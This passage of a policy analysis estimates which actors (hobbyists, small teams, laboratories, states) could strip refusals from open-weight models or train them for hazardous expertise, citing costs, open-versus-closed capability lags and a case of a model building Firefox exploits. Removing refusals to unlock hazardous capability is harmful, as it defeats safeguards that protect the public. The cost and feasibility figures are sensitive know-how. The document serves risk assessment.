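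A hobbyist who wants to add capability by training a model on existing material can pay for the computing (about $50 in the Deep Ignorance experiment) and can increasingly get the machine-learning skill from software. The material is often free to download. The hobbyist can run multiple-choice tests but can't judge the model's performance beyond them. New expert data is out of reach outside a field the hobbyist already knows, since even a modest project might need $440,000 of specialist labour.

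### Copying a specialist model or waiting for a better one

If someone publishes a specialist model, a hobbyist can get its capability by downloading it. Google and EPFL have published medical models, so people who want one don't have to repeat the work of the doctors or engineers. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that fine-tuned models received 21% of downloads on Hugging Face and models with further pretraining received 16%. Those shares include models trained only to be more pleasant to talk to, so they don't measure how many people gain a new capability this way.

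A hazardous specialist model would spread as easily as a general model with its refusals removed, but someone would first have to build and publish it. 10a Labs found over a thousand accounts that had removed refusals, and there is no comparable count of people publishing expert models for a dangerous field. Hosts would also find a specialist model easier to identify and restrict, because a general model without refusals has many legitimate users. Even so, after a single leak or reckless release, others could use the specialist model without doing the work of building it.

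Anyone who can't find a suitable specialist model can wait for a better general one. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points on Epoch's index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Estimates for cybersecurity are similar or somewhat longer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) gives a lag of 4 to 7 months. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as a closed model released four months earlier, and on long simulated attacks it matched one released nearly seven months earlier. CAISI's separate assessment also put GLM-5.2 level with a February 2026 model on cyber tasks, but found its overall capability closer to that of a December 2025 model, released six months before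 GLM-5.2. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate of 6 to 7 months for cyber tasks.

These figures are imprecise. Epoch AI's score for Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight model of April 2026 in its data, has an uncertainty range of 148.4 to 159.3, which includes the scores of both a closed model from late 2025 and GPT-5.5, which came out that month. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong forum post, suggests that public tests may understate the gap by almost a factor of two, because open-weight models do worse on tests whose questions are private. That would make the four-month gap nearly eight months. But it also notes that people running private tests often reach open-weight models through outside companies, which may serve degraded versions and make the gap look larger than it is.

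Even eight months is not long compared with a training project. The specialist work in the $440,000 estimate would take five full-time people 22 weeks (about five months), not counting recruitment and failed runs. By then, a new release might well have overtaken the model they were improving, as Llama 3.1 overtook Meditron.

Waiting is especially attractive to someone with little money because it costs almost no money, but a hobbyist may have to wait longer than the owner of a large machine. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics processor matched frontier performance within a year.

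Waiting works only for abilities that developers of general-purpose models build in and then release. Closed models have to acquire the ability first. Developers may also remove it, as Moonshot says it partly did with Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, or stop publishing weights. AISI cautions that its cyber results can't be applied to other subjects, and none of these estimates gives a separate lag for practical biology. Someone who needs a rare skill with little commercial value could wait for years, so capability training still has an advantage in such cases.

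### A small skilled team

A team of three to five people who can train models, with perhaps $50,000 to spend, can meet all the costs of removing refusals, even from the largest models. Renting eight processors for a week would cost about $6,700, so the team can afford its own testing and several failed attempts. This conclusion is partly an inference, because the evidence on the largest models is second-hand.

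Such a team can also do capability training on existing material, as Isaac and Gervais did on small models, working as a pair. At the larger end, a team could repeat the $1,065 Apertus run 20 times for less than half of its $50,000, so computing costs would rarely stop it.

A team's access to subject expertise depends on its members. A team with a specialist doesn't have to pay for that person's time and can tell good answers from bad ones. But one specialist has limited time, and machine-written examples could save some of it only where a model already knows the subject. Without a specialist, the team would have to hire one, and in a hazardous field that person would have to be both qualified and willing. No published price list covers such a hire, and the usual $100 an hour is probably far too low.

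Among actors with small budgets, a skilled team also gains the most from using a capable model well. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 for each of six releases. The experiment needed researchers who could set up the task and recognise success. Using the model may cost such a team much more than removing its refusals, since $1,000 is hundreds of times what it costs to remove them from a mid-sized model.

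### A company or university laboratory

Universities and companies have done nearly all the work described here, so the evidence is strongest for them. A university with a medical school or a biology department already employs the specialists that a small team would have to recruit. Companies can buy what they lack, as OpenAI did when it commissioned its debugging test.

The attacker that OpenAI imagined is closest to a well-funded laboratory. The main constraint on such a laboratory is specialist time rather than money for processors, because doctors and biologists have other work to do. Data is also a constraint, because some of the best, such as the chest X-rays that Google used, belongs to hospitals or other companies.

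Companies answer to owners, insurers and regulators, and universities answer to ethics committees and safety officers, so neither is likely, as an institution, to set out to build a dangerous specialist model. That is an inference about motives, and it doesn't cover one employee with access to the processors and data. Such a person could use, for free, most of what a small team would have to pay for.

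Expert capability is more likely to spread from this group to others through legitimate work, as in METR's example of the biology start-up that publishes its model. Models with their refusals removed also spread this way. 10a Labs describes a company that commissioned a refusal-free version of a 24-billion-parameter model, after which other people published 73 repackaged copies.

### A state

A wealthy state can meet all six costs for both modifications. The computing used to train gpt-oss-120b cost an estimated $10.5 million, which is small next to a defence budget, and UK AISI's part in the Deep Ignorance experiment shows that some governments also have the staff. Such a state could train a comparable model without refusals, so published weights mainly save it time.

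Open-weight models matter more to a state with money but few AI researchers, which could start from a released model and concentrate on adding subject expertise. A government may already have that expertise in military laboratories, hospitals or intelligence agencies. Some of it is secret, so an outsider could not download it or wait for a commercial model to learn it. A small or poor state may have no more resources than a mid-sized company.

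A larger budget doesn't remove every delay. A model may need results from experiments that nobody has done yet, and spending more on those experiments doesn't make cells grow faster.

The evidence about states is mostly indirect. NPR quotes Samuel Hunter, of a research centre supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, as saying that law enforcement may use altered models to simulate terrorist attacks. That use would require only removing refusals. None of the studies here documents a government training an open-weight model to have expertise in a hazardous field. A government that did so would have good reason to keep it secret, so the lack of public examples is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened.
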